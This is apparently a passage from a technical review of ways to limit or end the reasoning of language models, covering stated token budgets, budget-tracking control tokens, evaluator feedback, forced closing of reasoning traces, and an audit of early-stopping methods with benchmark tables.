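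### Replications and newer models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication of these ConciseHint results or a test of the method on a model released that year. The agent tests by Huang and colleagues are independent, but they used different tasks and older models. Luo and Chen compare five ways of shortening reasoning without training, but do not include ConciseHint.

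Luo and Chen's results for prompts suggest that savings may not carry over to other models. On AIME 2025 and AMC problems, the prompt that worked well on Qwen3-32B saved 8% on LG's EXAONE-4.0 and 14% on IBM's Granite-4.2. They attribute this to how closely each model follows the request. A repeated hint is also a request, so the savings on Qwen3 poorly predict those on other model families.

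## Telling the model how much budget it has

Asking a model to be brief doesn't specify how brief it should be. An operator who has to keep each answer under a certain cost or waiting time can instead give the model a numerical budget. This can go in the prompt, at the start of the reasoning trace, or at several points within the trace.

### A number stated once

Verma prompted two Qwen3 models to keep their reasoning on GSM8K problems under a set number of tokens. Each cell gives the mean number of thinking tokens and the accuracy over five seeds.

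| Requested budget | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433, 92.0% | 397, 97.3% |
| 512 | 667, 90.0% | 479, 94.0% |
| 1,024 | 735, 89.3% | 565, 96.7% |

Both models overshot the smallest budget and stayed well below the largest. Qwen3-8B exceeded 256 tokens on 82.5% of problems and 1,024 on 15.7%. Accuracy varied no more across budgets than it does between seeds, so a larger budget did not help on these easy problems.

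Verma concludes that the number controls neither the length of the reasoning nor its accuracy, because each model drifts towards a length set by the problem. That is a little too strong for length, since quadrupling the requested budget lengthened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 70%. Any number may also act as a general request to be brief. Tang and colleagues made no such request and measured 2,382 tokens for the same model on the same benchmark, including the question and answer. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but even the loosest budget probably shortened the reasoning a good deal.

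The stated budget had less influence on harder problems. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) inserted the cue "You have a N-token reasoning budget." right after the start-of-thinking marker, with N set to 4,000 or 16,000, while the real limit was 64,000. They tested Qwen3.5-4B and two copies that they had trained by reinforcement learning with one of the cues in place, using AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The table gives accuracy and mean output length.

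| Model | Cue | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4,000 | 76.1%, 27,300 | 76.1%, 23,400 |
| Untrained | 16,000 | 76.1%, 27,300 | 77.2%, 23,400 |
| Trained with the 4,000 cue | 4,000 | 52.2%, 5,600 | 38.3%, 2,500 |
| Trained with the 16,000 cue | 16,000 | 65.0%, 10,600 | 59.4%, 9,300 |

The untrained model averaged 23,400 tokens whether the cue gave a budget of 4,000 or 16,000 tokens, so the 14% reduction seems to come from mentioning a budget at all, not from the number. Moving the cue to the user's prompt or the system prompt made little difference.

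In the model trained with the 4,000 cue, the same sentence more than halved the length and lowered accuracy by 14 points. That loss is too large to explain by chance, while the 5.6-point loss with the 16,000 cue is only about one standard error. The paper describes a common limit of 64,000 tokens but also mentions cutting the trained models off at the stated budget, so it is unclear which limit applied in these runs. If the models were cut off at the stated budget, unfinished traces account for some of the lost accuracy.

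Most of the shortening came from training rather than from the budget cue. Even without a stated budget, training reduced the average output from 27,300 tokens to 5,600 and accuracy from 76.1% to 52.2%. Adding the cue removed another 3,100 tokens.

A ceiling requested through an API can have even less effect. In Kraishan's test, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest nonzero ceiling of 1,024 tokens. Raising that ceiling eightfold increased average reasoning length only from 1,555 to 1,617 tokens for DeepSeek-R1 and from 1,321 to 1,436 for Qwen3. Both models still used more than 1,000 tokens when the requested ceiling was zero. These results may reflect the hosting services more than the models, since a service can ignore the setting and never pass the number to the model. The questions were also short decision problems that rarely needed 4,000 tokens, so the higher ceilings would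 rarely have restricted the reasoning even if enforced.

Requests in the prompt are unreliable for programming too. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, tested seven open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with a limit of 32,000 output tokens. On several combinations of model and benchmark, more than half of the outputs reached the limit before the reasoning ended. Steering through the prompt greatly reduced this for some models, but it worked inconsistently and sometimes lowered accuracy. Of the outputs that ran out of tokens, 94% contained a loop, meaning a passage repeated at least three times over 2,000 characters or more. A budget stated in the prompt, thousands of tokens earlier, seems unlikely to get a model out of such a loop.

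### Reminders at fractions of the budget

A number at the start does not tell the model how much of the budget it has used. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *BudgetThinker*, supply that information during the trace. They divide the budget into eight equal parts and insert a different control token at the start of each part. The control tokens are new entries in the model's vocabulary, and each one stands for a fraction of the budget. Their positions are

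position of control token k + 1 = k × ⌊B / 8⌋, for k = 0, 1, ..., 7

where B is the budget and the brackets mean rounding down. With a budget of 4,000, the tokens go in at 0, 500, 1,000 and so on up to 3,500. (The paper lists the remaining fractions as 7/8 down to 1/8, which makes only seven. The eighth is presumably the token that the formula puts at the very start.) Each control token goes after everything the model has written so far, so the server has nothing to reread.

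A new token has no meaning for the model until training gives it one. BudgetThinker's first training stage uses about 41,000 problems with worked solutions of up to 10,000 tokens:

1. Round the length of the solution up to the next multiple of 50 and use the result as its budget. A solution of 1,234 tokens gets a budget of 1,250.
2. Add a request to answer within that budget to the question.
3. Insert the eight control tokens into the solution.
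4. Train the model to reproduce the result.

Because of the rounding, solutions are usually slightly shorter than their budgets. Wen, Wu and colleagues intend this to teach the model to stop when it has finished instead of padding the output. But the gap is never more than 49 tokens, so the model also learns that a solution uses nearly all of its budget. It may therefore reason longer than it needs to on an easy question with a generous budget.

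The second stage is reinforcement learning on 14,000 mathematics problems. The program samples several outputs for each problem and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average reward:

reward = 0.7 × correct + 0.15 × format + 0.15 × max(1 − γ × ((B − L) / B)², 0)

"Correct" and "format" are each 1 or 0, and L is the length of the output. The penalty factor γ is 1 for outputs within the budget and 16 for longer ones. With a budget of 4,000 tokens, the length term is 0.75 for an output of either 2,000 or 4,500 tokens, and it reaches zero at 5,000. A correct answer that goes far over budget still scores 0.85, while a wrong answer can score at most 0.30, so accuracy counts for much more than length. Training starts with a budget of 6,000 tokens and moves to 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000. The last stage mixes all four so that the model doesn't lose the ability to use the longer ones.

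The tests used distilled DeepSeek models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The serving program cut off any reasoning that reached the budget and allowed another 50 tokens for the answer. The table shows accuracy on AIME24 for the smaller model. ThinkPrune is a version trained to reason briefly without control tokens.

| Budget | Original | ThinkPrune | BudgetThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 14.80% | 15.22% | 16.25% |
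| 4,000 | 23.28% | 22.78% | 23.80% |
| 6,000 | 25.71% | 25.22% | 25.63% |
| 10,000 | 28.88% | 27.80% | 28.90% |

On AIME problems, BudgetThinker's largest gain over the original model is 1.45 points, at a budget of 2,000 tokens. With 64 answers per question, that is about 1.2 standard errors, and there is no gain at 6,000 or 10,000. On MATH-500 and the 2023 AMC problems, the paper reports average gains of 4.2% over the original model and 5.7% over ThinkPrune. Wen, Wu and colleagues suggest that AIME problems need long reasoning, so limiting the length doesn't improve the solutions. That is plausible, since a control token can signal that the budget is running out but can't make a 6,000-token argument fit into 2,000.

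BudgetThinker's gain over the original model on easier problems may have come from its extra training in mathematics rather than from the control tokens. A comparison of four versions on MATH-500 is better evidence of the tokens' effect. One version had no control tokens, one had them every 50 tokens, one had them every 250, and one had the standard eight per budget. The standard version performed best, and an interval of 250 worked better than one of 50.

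The researchers think a model learns more easily from fractions than from fixed intervals, and that sparse signals disturb it less. The amount of practice the model gets with each control token may also matter. An interval of 50 tokens requires 200 different control tokens for a budget of 10,000, and the later ones appear only in the longest training examples. With fractions, the model sees the same eight control tokens at every budget.

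The next table shows how often the 1.5-billion-parameter model finished within its budget on MATH-500, after each stage of reinforcement learning.

| Budgets used in training so far | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 47.0% | 67.8% | 76.2% | 85.6% |
| 6,000 and 4,000 | 62.8% | 78.6% | 85.8% | 93.8% |
| 6,000, 4,000 and 3,000 | 66.4% | 84.6% | 89.8% | 95.4% |
| 6,000, 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000 | 86.8% | 95.4% | 97.2% | 98.6% |
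| The same four, then mixed | 79.8% | 95.4% | 95.0% | 97.2% |

The model had control tokens at every stage, but it met the 2,000-token budget less than half the time until it had trained on smaller budgets. It also got better at meeting a 10,000-token budget, which none of these stages used, and this suggests that it was partly learning to write less. The control tokens probably affect length too, because BudgetThinker's finished outputs used more of the budget than ThinkPrune's did. After all the training, one output in five still ran into the 2,000-token limit, so an operator who needs a guarantee has to cut the reasoning off.

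### A released model that keeps its own count

ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, an open-weight model from August 2025, writes its own budget reminders as it reasons. The series' model card, ByteDance Seed's *Seed-OSS-36B-Base-woSyn* (2025), describes how the model periodically estimates how much of its budget it has used and how much remains. When the budget runs out, the model stops reasoning and answers. The operator sets the budget and doesn't have to insert any text.

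vLLM's *Seed-OSS-36B Usage Guide* shows this on a word problem about selling eggs, with a budget of 512 tokens. The model wrote reminders at what it counted as 138, 260 and 395 tokens, roughly every quarter of the budget, and then a sentence saying that the budget was exhausted.

The model's counts are only estimates. It counted 138 tokens for the first 38 words of its trace, but only 122 more for the next 82 words. English text usually takes about 1.3 tokens per word, so the first passage was probably around 50 tokens, and the model's figure is far too high unless it included the question. The model also used some of its last hundred or so tokens to repeat a sum it had already done, so the example doesn't suggest that a budget makes the model stop once it has an answer.

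ByteDance advises using multiples of 512 because it trained the model extensively on those budgets. For anything below 512, it recommends a budget of 0, which makes the model answer directly. Scores on AIME and LiveCodeBench rise with the budget, so a small budget reduces accuracy on hard problems. The model card does not report how closely the length of the reasoning follows the requested budget. An operator would have to measure this by counting tokens with the serving program, not by relying on the model's own reminders.

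### Feedback from a second model or a person

A count of remaining tokens doesn't indicate whether the model's reasoning is finished. In Think-with-Me, the method from *Beyond Model Scaling* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a second model or a person judges this by reading the trace. The method pauses the reasoning whenever the model writes a word such as "wait", which often introduces a check or a new approach. In the paper's tests on 200 MATH-500 questions, continuing to reason at these words raised accuracy when the model didn't yet have the right answer and lowered it when the model did.

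At each pause, the evaluator judges whether the steps are sound and whether they have reached a final answer. It then writes feedback telling the model to stop, continue, correct a mistake or fill a gap. The program inserts this feedback between special tags, and the model resumes. After ten rounds of feedback, the program closes the trace itself.

Wang, Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning on problems from the MATH training set to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to respond to the feedback. A correct answer earned 1 point, and the right format earned another. A length term ranged from 0.5 for the shortest output in each group, if it was correct, to −0.5 for the longest. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights, then merged them into the model.

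The main tests used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the evaluator and a context window of 8,000 tokens (8K below). Each cell gives accuracy and mean thinking length, which includes the feedback.

| Model and window | MATH-500 | AIME24 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 7B model, 8K | 84.1%, 1,864 | 40.0%, 3,375 | 22.3%, 5,021 |
| Original with a request to be concise, 8K | 88.2%, 1,259 | 52.7%, 2,573 | 32.0%, 4,120 |
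| Think-with-Me, 8K | 90.6%, 1,082 | 73.9%, 1,183 | 65.2%, 1,136 |
| QwQ-32B, 8K | 84.3%, 2,540 | 66.7%, 4,053 | 37.4%, 5,585 |
| Original 7B model, 32K | 87.6%, 3,464 | 50.0%, 5,608 | 27.5%, 17,041 |
| QwQ-32B, 32K | 92.5%, 3,266 | 73.3%, 8,794 | 53.2%, 11,732 |

The paper's abstract highlights the AIME24 result with the 8K window, where Think-with-Me scored 7.19 points higher than QwQ-32B and shortened reasoning by 81%. But the lengths in the table give a reduction of 71%. Other tables in the paper list Think-with-Me's length as 1,998 tokens, which would make the reduction 51%.

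The 8K comparison is an unfair test of QwQ-32B's reasoning. Its average trace on AIME24 with a 32K window is longer than 8K, so the smaller window must have cut off many attempts. With the larger window, Think-with-Me's lead shrinks to half a point, although its reasoning is still far shorter. The original 7B model is at the same disadvantage. Asking it to be concise raised its AIME24 score by 13 points at 8K, probably because more of its reasoning fit. The comparison is reasonable for an operator whose system has an 8K limit.

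The window doesn't explain the whole improvement, since even with 32K the original model scored 24 points below Think-with-Me on AIME24. But the evaluator is about ten times the size of the model it guides, and the result depends on the evaluator's quality. The AIME24 score was 63.3% with a 32-billion-parameter evaluator and 76.6% with the much larger Kimi K2. Some of the improvement may come from the larger model finding errors that the smaller one would have missed.

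Without training, feedback lowered the 7B model's scores to 33.8% on AIME24 and 75.2% on MATH-500. Pausing at fixed lengths instead of at words such as "wait" reduced the AIME24 score to 38.3%. In the tests of MetaCtrl, however, pausing at transition words worked much worse than pausing at the ends of paragraphs. The best place to pause may depend on where the pauses came during training.

Some of the scores should be treated with caution. The original model's 22.3% on GPQA-Diamond is below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so many of its answers were probably missing or in a form the scorer couldn't read. When Wang, Hu and colleagues reran the automatic evaluator to compare it with human feedback, it scored 65.6% on AIME24 and 55.6% on AIME25, the 2025 edition, compared with 73.9% and 71.4% in the main test. The gap on AIME25 is nearly three standard errors, which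 is hard to attribute to chance.

In that smaller test, accuracy with human feedback was 61.6% on AIME24 and 61.1% on AIME25, about the same as with feedback from the 72-billion-parameter model. People also wrote less, averaging 47 tokens of feedback per AIME24 question compared with the model's 389. Reading and responding took them about 27 seconds per question, which could be practical for a few important problems but not for a busy service.

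The evaluator's computation offsets much of the saving from shorter reasoning. A 72-billion-parameter model needs about ten times as much computation per token as a 7-billion-parameter one. On AIME24, the evaluator's 389 tokens of feedback take about as much computation as 3,900 tokens from the smaller model, which also generates about 1,600 of its own. The total is equivalent to 5,500 tokens, compared with 3,375 for the original model at 8K and 5,608 at 32K. On GPQA-Diamond, the equivalent total is about 3,300, still well below the original's 5,021. These estimates leave out the computation the evaluator uses to read the trace at each pause.

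Feedback also adds waiting time. On AIME24, the evaluator took 22 seconds per question, on top of 37 seconds for the model's reasoning. On LiveCodeBench, the evaluator took longer than the reasoning. The "thinking length" in the table counts feedback tokens and the smaller model's tokens equally, although they differ in cost, so total cost and time are a better comparison for an operator.

### Why a bare number works poorly

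To follow a budget, a model has to track how much it has written and be able to finish in the remaining space. Stating the budget in the prompt helps with neither. Most models probably get little practice counting their own tokens, and Seed-OSS's first reminder suggests that counting is difficult even for a model trained to do it. The serving program has the exact count, so inserted reminders can solve the counting part of the problem.

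A model given the token count still has no guidance on which steps to leave out or when to settle on an answer. Training can teach this by rewarding outputs that are correct and short enough. It can also make a model reason briefly even when no budget is stated. In a separate experiment without cues, Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with a fixed limit of 4,000 tokens. On AIME, the trained model scored 34.8 points higher than the original when both had 4,000 tokens, but 30.2 points lower when both had 64,000, having lost most of its ability to benefit from a longer trace.

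BudgetThinker's mix of budgets may protect against this. Its accuracy on AIME24 kept rising up to 10,000 tokens, where it matched the original model's, but longer budgets weren't tested. Anyone who trains a model to follow budgets should include the longest budget it will need and compare its accuracy with the original model's at that length. For a model without this training, a stated number is best treated as another way of asking for brevity. The operator can try several numbers on held-out questions and choose one based on the length of the reasoning it produces.

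## Ending the reasoning with an inserted closing text

A stated budget relies on the model to stop in time. With a forced close, the program ends the reasoning by inserting the end-of-thinking marker, often after a sentence about limited time. The model then answers from the reasoning it has done so far. The program can close every trace at the same length, or check each trace as it grows and close it once the answer seems ready.

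### Budget forcing

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced the fixed-length version in *s1* and called it budget forcing. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-following model, on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models. Their program shortens the model's reasoning by inserting the end-of-thinking marker at the limit, optionally with "Final Answer:". It can also lengthen the reasoning by blocking the marker and inserting "Wait" instead.

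In one example, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry", gets 2 and starts to end its reasoning. After "Wait" is inserted, it rereads the question, counts again and gets 3. Repeatedly inserting "Wait" raised accuracy on AIME24 from 50.0% to 56.7%, but that is only two more correct answers on 30 questions, each answered once. The gain leveled off at six insertions, and blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often sent the model into loops.

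The forced close kept the reasoning within the limit in all five test runs, while a limit stated in the prompt held in only two. A very high limit can even improve accuracy slightly, because it forces a model stuck in a loop to give its best guess. With a limit of about 30,000 tokens, the model got two more questions right on both MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond.

Muennighoff and colleagues also tried sampling complete traces until one fit under the limit. Accuracy on AIME24 was higher with small limits than with large ones. They suggest that in short traces the model tends to be on the right track from the start, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking. If so, the high accuracy of short traces is not evidence that cutting off a long trace would improve its answer.

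### The closing text

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a closing text worded as if the model had written it. The text reads, "Considering the limited time by the user, I have to give the solution based ..." and is followed by the end-of-thinking marker. Qwen's developers didn't train the model to answer from unfinished reasoning, but they report that this ability emerged when they trained one model to work both with and without reasoning.

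Qwen's *Quickstart* gives code for the forced close, which runs the model twice:

1. Let the model generate up to the reasoning limit.
2. Check whether it has already closed the trace. If it has, leave the text as it is.
3. If it hasn't, add the closing text, which takes 24 tokens.
4. Let the model continue until it finishes its answer or reaches the overall output limit.

The operator may not have to write this loop. According to the *Quickstart*, Alibaba Cloud's service has the feature built in, and the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar setting in recent versions of vLLM.

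Other projects use different closing texts. For chart editing, *REChart* (2026) inserts "Time is up." and a sentence asking for the final answer. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) ends the reasoning more gradually. At around 95% of the limit, the program raises the probability of a newline and of the end-of-thinking marker, and inserts both only if the model reaches the limit anyway.

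In *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025), NVIDIA tested a 12-billion-parameter model for text, images and video with reasoning limits of 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 tokens, each followed by a grace period of 500 tokens. The grace period presumably lets the model finish a step before the closing text is inserted. On several tasks, the best of these limits gave higher accuracy than unrestricted reasoning, which could run to 16,384 tokens. NVIDIA suggests that the limits cut off loops and needlessly long reasoning. Choosing the best limit for each task after seeing the scores also makes the gain look larger than an operator should expect.

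A limit of zero is a poor way to turn reasoning off. Qwen recommends limits above 1,024 tokens and advises anyone who wants no reasoning to use the model's off switch. For some newer models, a zero limit is not equivalent to the off switch, which also changes other parts of the prompt. In *S1Arena-MM* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B and models from the Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma families were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate on images and video when their reasoning was closed immediately than when it was switched off.

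### Limits on code reasoning

A forced close is most useful when the model would otherwise never answer. The Mellum2 developers found that Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B sometimes reasoned without ever closing the trace, so they set a limit of 32,000 tokens. They consider the small Qwen models difficult to use in reasoning mode without such a limit.

Twist and colleagues saw the same failure in their tests of seven open models on code, where most of the traces that ran out of tokens had fallen into loops. They then inserted a bare end-of-thinking marker at limits from 0 to 28,000 tokens, in steps of 4,000, while keeping the overall output limit at 32,000. Averaged over six sets of problems, the limits had these effects:

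- CodeReason-7B, which NVIDIA trained for programming, gained almost 20 percentage points at a moderate limit.
- Qwen3-8B, OLMo3-7B and Llama-R1-8B also did better with a suitable limit than without one.
- Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B matched or slightly exceeded their unrestricted scores.
- OpenReason-7B, NVIDIA's general reasoning model, did best with a limit of 0.

No single limit suited every model, or even every task for one model. On competitive programming, the two larger Qwen models often kept improving as the limit rose. On short questions about what a function returns, or which input produces a given output, the Qwen models got most of the benefit in the first few thousand tokens.

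At the best limit for Llama-R1-8B, the model's average output fell from about 15,000 tokens to 7,900. The tokens it used per correct answer fell even more sharply, from roughly 300,000 to 61,000, because it also answered more questions correctly. Twist and colleagues chose the best limits after seeing the scores, so these savings are an upper bound.

The models always picked the most probable token in these tests. Qwen warns against that setting for reasoning with Qwen3, because it can cause endless repetition. With the recommended settings, the Qwen models might loop less and gain less from a limit.

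Length alone is also a weak sign that a trace has failed. Of the traces that ran past 16,000 tokens but still led to an answer, 99% contained no detectable loop. A program that closed a trace when it found a loop, and otherwise let it run to a much higher token limit, might therefore cut off useful reasoning less often. Twist and colleagues didn't test this.

### Stopping when the answer seems ready

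A fixed limit treats every question alike. Adaptive methods look for signs that the model already has its answer, and DEER is a well-known example. It works as follows, according to *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) and the survey *Don't Overthink It* (2025):

1. Watch for a word such as "wait".
2. Replace it with a prompt for the final answer, including an open answer box.
3. Let the model write a trial answer, and record the probability it gave each token.
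4. Average these probabilities to get a confidence score.
5. If the score passes a threshold, close the trace and have the model answer. Otherwise, discard the trial answer and let the reasoning continue.

In the robe example, DEER would pause at "Wait, half of what?", before the model has added up the bolts. Suppose the trial answer is "3 bolts", with a probability of 0.99 for "3" and 0.93 for "bolts". The geometric mean is 0.96, which is above a threshold of 0.95, so DEER stops the reasoning. If the probability of "bolts" were 0.90, the mean would be 0.94 and the reasoning would continue. The score can therefore depend on the probability the model assigns to the answer's wording as well as to the result.

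*When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident in their trial answers. For these models, DEER requires not only high confidence but also that the model generate the end-of-thinking marker itself after the trial answer. On MATH-500, a version that used only this marker was more accurate than one that used only the confidence score.

Other methods use different signals:

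- EntroCut measures how widely the model's probability is spread over possible next tokens, and stops when the spread is small.
- CoDE-Stop follows the confidence of trial answers over time, since wrong attempts tend to be long and to have unstable confidence.
- DTSR asks the model to rate whether its reasoning so far is sufficient.
- Answer Convergence and DynaSor collect trial answers at regular intervals and stop when enough of them agree.
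- PUMA looks for reasoning that repeats earlier steps, then checks whether trial answers have settled.
- Statistical Early Exit tracks signs of uncertainty in the trace.
- TERMINATOR and Thought Calibration use trained predictors that read the model's internal state.
- *LYNX* (2025) also reads the internal state, but only at words such as "hmm" and "wait", and lets the operator set a target for the rate of premature exits.

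### An audit of ten stopping methods

Papers introducing these methods usually report large savings. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026), which introduced CoDE-Stop, reports a 25 to 50% reduction in total tokens. In November 2026, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues published an independent comparison, *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*. It covers ten methods, all those above except LYNX, on five open models and eight benchmarks.

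Each model first answered every question with full reasoning, and the researchers saved the trace. They then replayed it from the beginning for each method. When a method stopped the replay, the model wrote a new answer from the part of the trace replayed so far. Because all the methods used the same traces, none could benefit from a luckier one. The token count included the trace, the final answer and anything the model generated to help decide when to stop. The researchers assumed perfect reuse of cached results and didn't measure waiting time.

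The comparison is a "hindsight oracle" that tries twelve fixed limits, from 512 to 32,768 tokens, on each question and picks the smallest one that gives a correct answer. It can't be used in practice because it requires the answer key.

The audit's efficiency score measures how close a method comes to the oracle. The researchers divide the gap between the accuracy without reasoning and the oracle's accuracy into 1,000 equal steps. For each step, they find the smallest token allowance per question at which the method reaches that accuracy, then divide the oracle's allowance by the method's. If the oracle needs 500 tokens and the method needs 2,000, the method scores 0.25 for that step. A step the method never reaches scores 0, and no step can score more than 1. The final score is the average over all the steps.

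The next table gives accuracy and efficiency scores averaged over mathematics and science benchmarks: AIME 2026, MATH-500, GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond and part of MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions. DTSR-1 is a variant of DTSR that makes better use of the cache.

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 38.1% | 46.9% |
| Full reasoning | 82.4% | 80.2% |
| Hindsight oracle | 89.4% | 86.5% |
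| Statistical Early Exit | 82.4%, 0.191 | 80.2%, 0.151 |
| PUMA | 79.9%, 0.278 | 65.1%, 0.108 |
| DEER | 77.3%, 0.381 | 68.6%, 0.223 |
| EntroCut | 77.3%, 0.380 | 70.0%, 0.269 |
| Answer Convergence | 74.1%, 0.289 | 65.6%, 0.164 |
| DynaSor | 70.9%, 0.286 | 51.9%, 0.079 |
| DTSR-1 | 70.4%, 0.281 | 52.9%, 0.126 |
| Thought Calibration | 66.1%, 0.216 | 30.8%, 0.019 |
| CoDE-Stop | 60.1%, 0.254 | 53.2%, 0.118 |
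| TERMINATOR | 45.0%, 0.089 | 57.2%, 0.079 |

Statistical Early Exit kept the accuracy of full reasoning but saved few tokens. The other methods lowered accuracy, often by a lot. On gpt-oss-20b, DEER had the highest efficiency score but gave about 29% more wrong answers than full reasoning. On Qwen3.5-4B, every method except Statistical Early Exit lost at least 10 points of accuracy.

Some methods might do better with settings chosen for each model. For DEER, Nguyen and colleagues list a confidence threshold of 0.95 but not the extra condition for overconfident Qwen models. If they left it out, that could explain part of DEER's loss on Qwen3.5-4B. They also retrained TERMINATOR and Thought Calibration. The results are still a fair warning to anyone planning to use one of these methods with its usual settings.

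A method can have a high efficiency score but unacceptable accuracy. The best score on mathematics and science, 0.406, came from combining DEER and EntroCut on Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model. The combination's accuracy was 45.8%, compared with 60.4% for full reasoning. The researchers had also chosen its settings by their scores on the test benchmarks. An operator should therefore check the accuracy loss first and use the efficiency score only to compare methods whose loss is acceptable.

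### Results by kind of question

DEER's results varied widely by subject. Each cell below gives accuracy without reasoning, with DEER and with full reasoning. The code problems come from LiveCodeBench. The factual questions come from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and HaluEval, which tests whether it can recognize made-up information.

| Model | Mathematics and science | Code | Factual questions |
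|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 29.7%, 57.3%, 60.4% | 27.8%, 41.3%, 41.5% | 52.5%, 55.9%, 55.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 38.1%, 77.3%, 82.4% | 38.5%, 52.8%, 51.0% | 53.6%, 59.4%, 61.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 46.9%, 68.6%, 80.2% | 25.4%, 37.0%, 42.4% | 52.4%, 46.5%, 56.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.3%, 74.0%, 82.1% | 35.6%, 44.5%, 53.0% | 58.7%, 58.1%, 63.5% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 26.9%, 72.7%, 76.6% | 19.1%, 36.5%, 38.2% | 49.4%, 56.5%, 54.0% |

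On code, DEER stayed within 2 points of full reasoning on three of the five models, but its efficiency scores there were 0.286, 0.074 and 0.026. Gemma 4 E4B was the only model to reach 0.15 on code with any method. Trial answers are less useful for programs because the first 20 tokens are typically imports and function declarations, which reveal little about whether the algorithm works. Nguyen and colleagues allowed 100 tokens for trial answers on code, and left out the methods that need a complete trial answer because generating whole programs would take too much computation.

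On factual questions, stopping early could be worse than not reasoning at all. With DEER, Qwen3.5-4B scored 5.9 points lower than it did without reasoning and used more tokens. The best efficiency score of any method on these questions was 0.044 for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.006 for Qwen3.5-9B.

The oracle beat full reasoning on every model and in every subject, by 6 to 10 points on mathematics and science, 3 to 13 on code and 5 to 19 on factual questions. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that early stopping has much unused potential. But the oracle counts a question as solved if any of up to twelve sampled answers is right, so some of its advantage is luck, and a real stopping rule could close only part of the gap. Luck would help most on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, and the factual questions, where the gap is largest, all have those formats.

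### Correct answers that later change

Longer reasoning sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one. For each correct early answer in the audit, Nguyen and colleagues checked the answers that other methods produced later in the same trace. For gpt-oss-20b, fewer than 4% of these later answers were wrong on AIME26, GSM8K and MATH-500, but 10% were wrong on TruthfulQA and 13% on GPQA-Diamond. The highest figure was 21%, for R1-Qwen3-8B on HaluEval.

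In one TruthfulQA example, gpt-oss-20b first classified two options as correct. It then generated a possible exception for trade secrets, wrongly rejected one of the options and did not correct the mistake.

Random sampling accounts for some of these reversals. To estimate how much, the researchers chose random stopping points and sampled eight answers at each. On average, accuracy fell between earlier and later points by 1.2 percentage points more than sampling noise would explain. The largest excess was 3.6 points, for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA. Extra reasoning therefore does some harm, but the effect is small on average.

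Stopping too early was a much more common failure. It was the main cause of wrong answers for most methods on both models analyzed, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-4B. An operator who is unsure which of two limits to set should therefore usually choose the higher one.

Agreement between trial answers isn't a complete safeguard either. In a close reading of 40 traces, 23 of 56 changes between right and wrong happened while the candidate answer written in the trace stayed the same. Waiting for agreement also lengthens the reasoning. Answer Convergence, as configured in the audit, needs ten matching answers at intervals of 128 tokens, so it can't end the reasoning before token 1,280. The model generates at least another 1,152 tokens after the right answer first appears.

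### Reasoning after the close

The end-of-thinking marker doesn't always end the reasoning. After early closes, nearly half of Qwen3.5-4B's answers contained signs that the model was still working on the problem. The rate was about 20% for Gemma 4 E4B and almost zero for gpt-oss-20b. For most models the rate fell when the close came later, but for Qwen3.5-4B it rose again near the end of the trace.

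These rates come from a search for thinking markers and for words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually". Some matches will be false, since "actually" is common in ordinary answers, and the search misses reasoning that contains none of them. The audit closed its traces with the bare marker, so it doesn't show whether Qwen's closing sentence would have made a difference.

Even when the answer was right, the shortened trace usually supported it less well. Nguyen and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, score from 10 to 100 how well the reasoning before the close justified the final answer. They compared DEER, EntroCut, DTSR-1 and TERMINATOR with full reasoning on four models and four benchmarks. Among correct answers, the average score was lower with early stopping in 63 of the 64 comparisons. For DEER, the drop ranged from 3.6 points on Qwen3.5-4B's GPQA-Diamond answers to 27.0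 on Qwen3.5-9B's TruthfulQA answers.

Some drop is expected because a shorter trace contains fewer steps and checks. The scores also come from a single automated judge. Even with full reasoning, some outputs scored low, and nearly half of those contradicted their own final answer. But the result was consistent, which suggests that a correct answer after an early close can rest on incomplete reasoning or a guess.

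### Choosing a limit

The model isn't told where the program will close the trace, so a limit doesn't affect the reasoning before that point. *ThinkJev* (2026) uses this to test many limits with a single trace. The program saves the trace, cuts copies of it at several lengths, adds the same closing text to each and collects the answers. Cutting a 10,000-token trace at 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens shows what would have happened at all four limits, and the model only has to generate one trace and four answers. The shortcut fails if the prompt also states the limit, because the model might then reason differently from the start.

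The operator can run this test on held-out questions of each kind, choose the smallest limit with an acceptable loss of accuracy, and confirm it on new questions.

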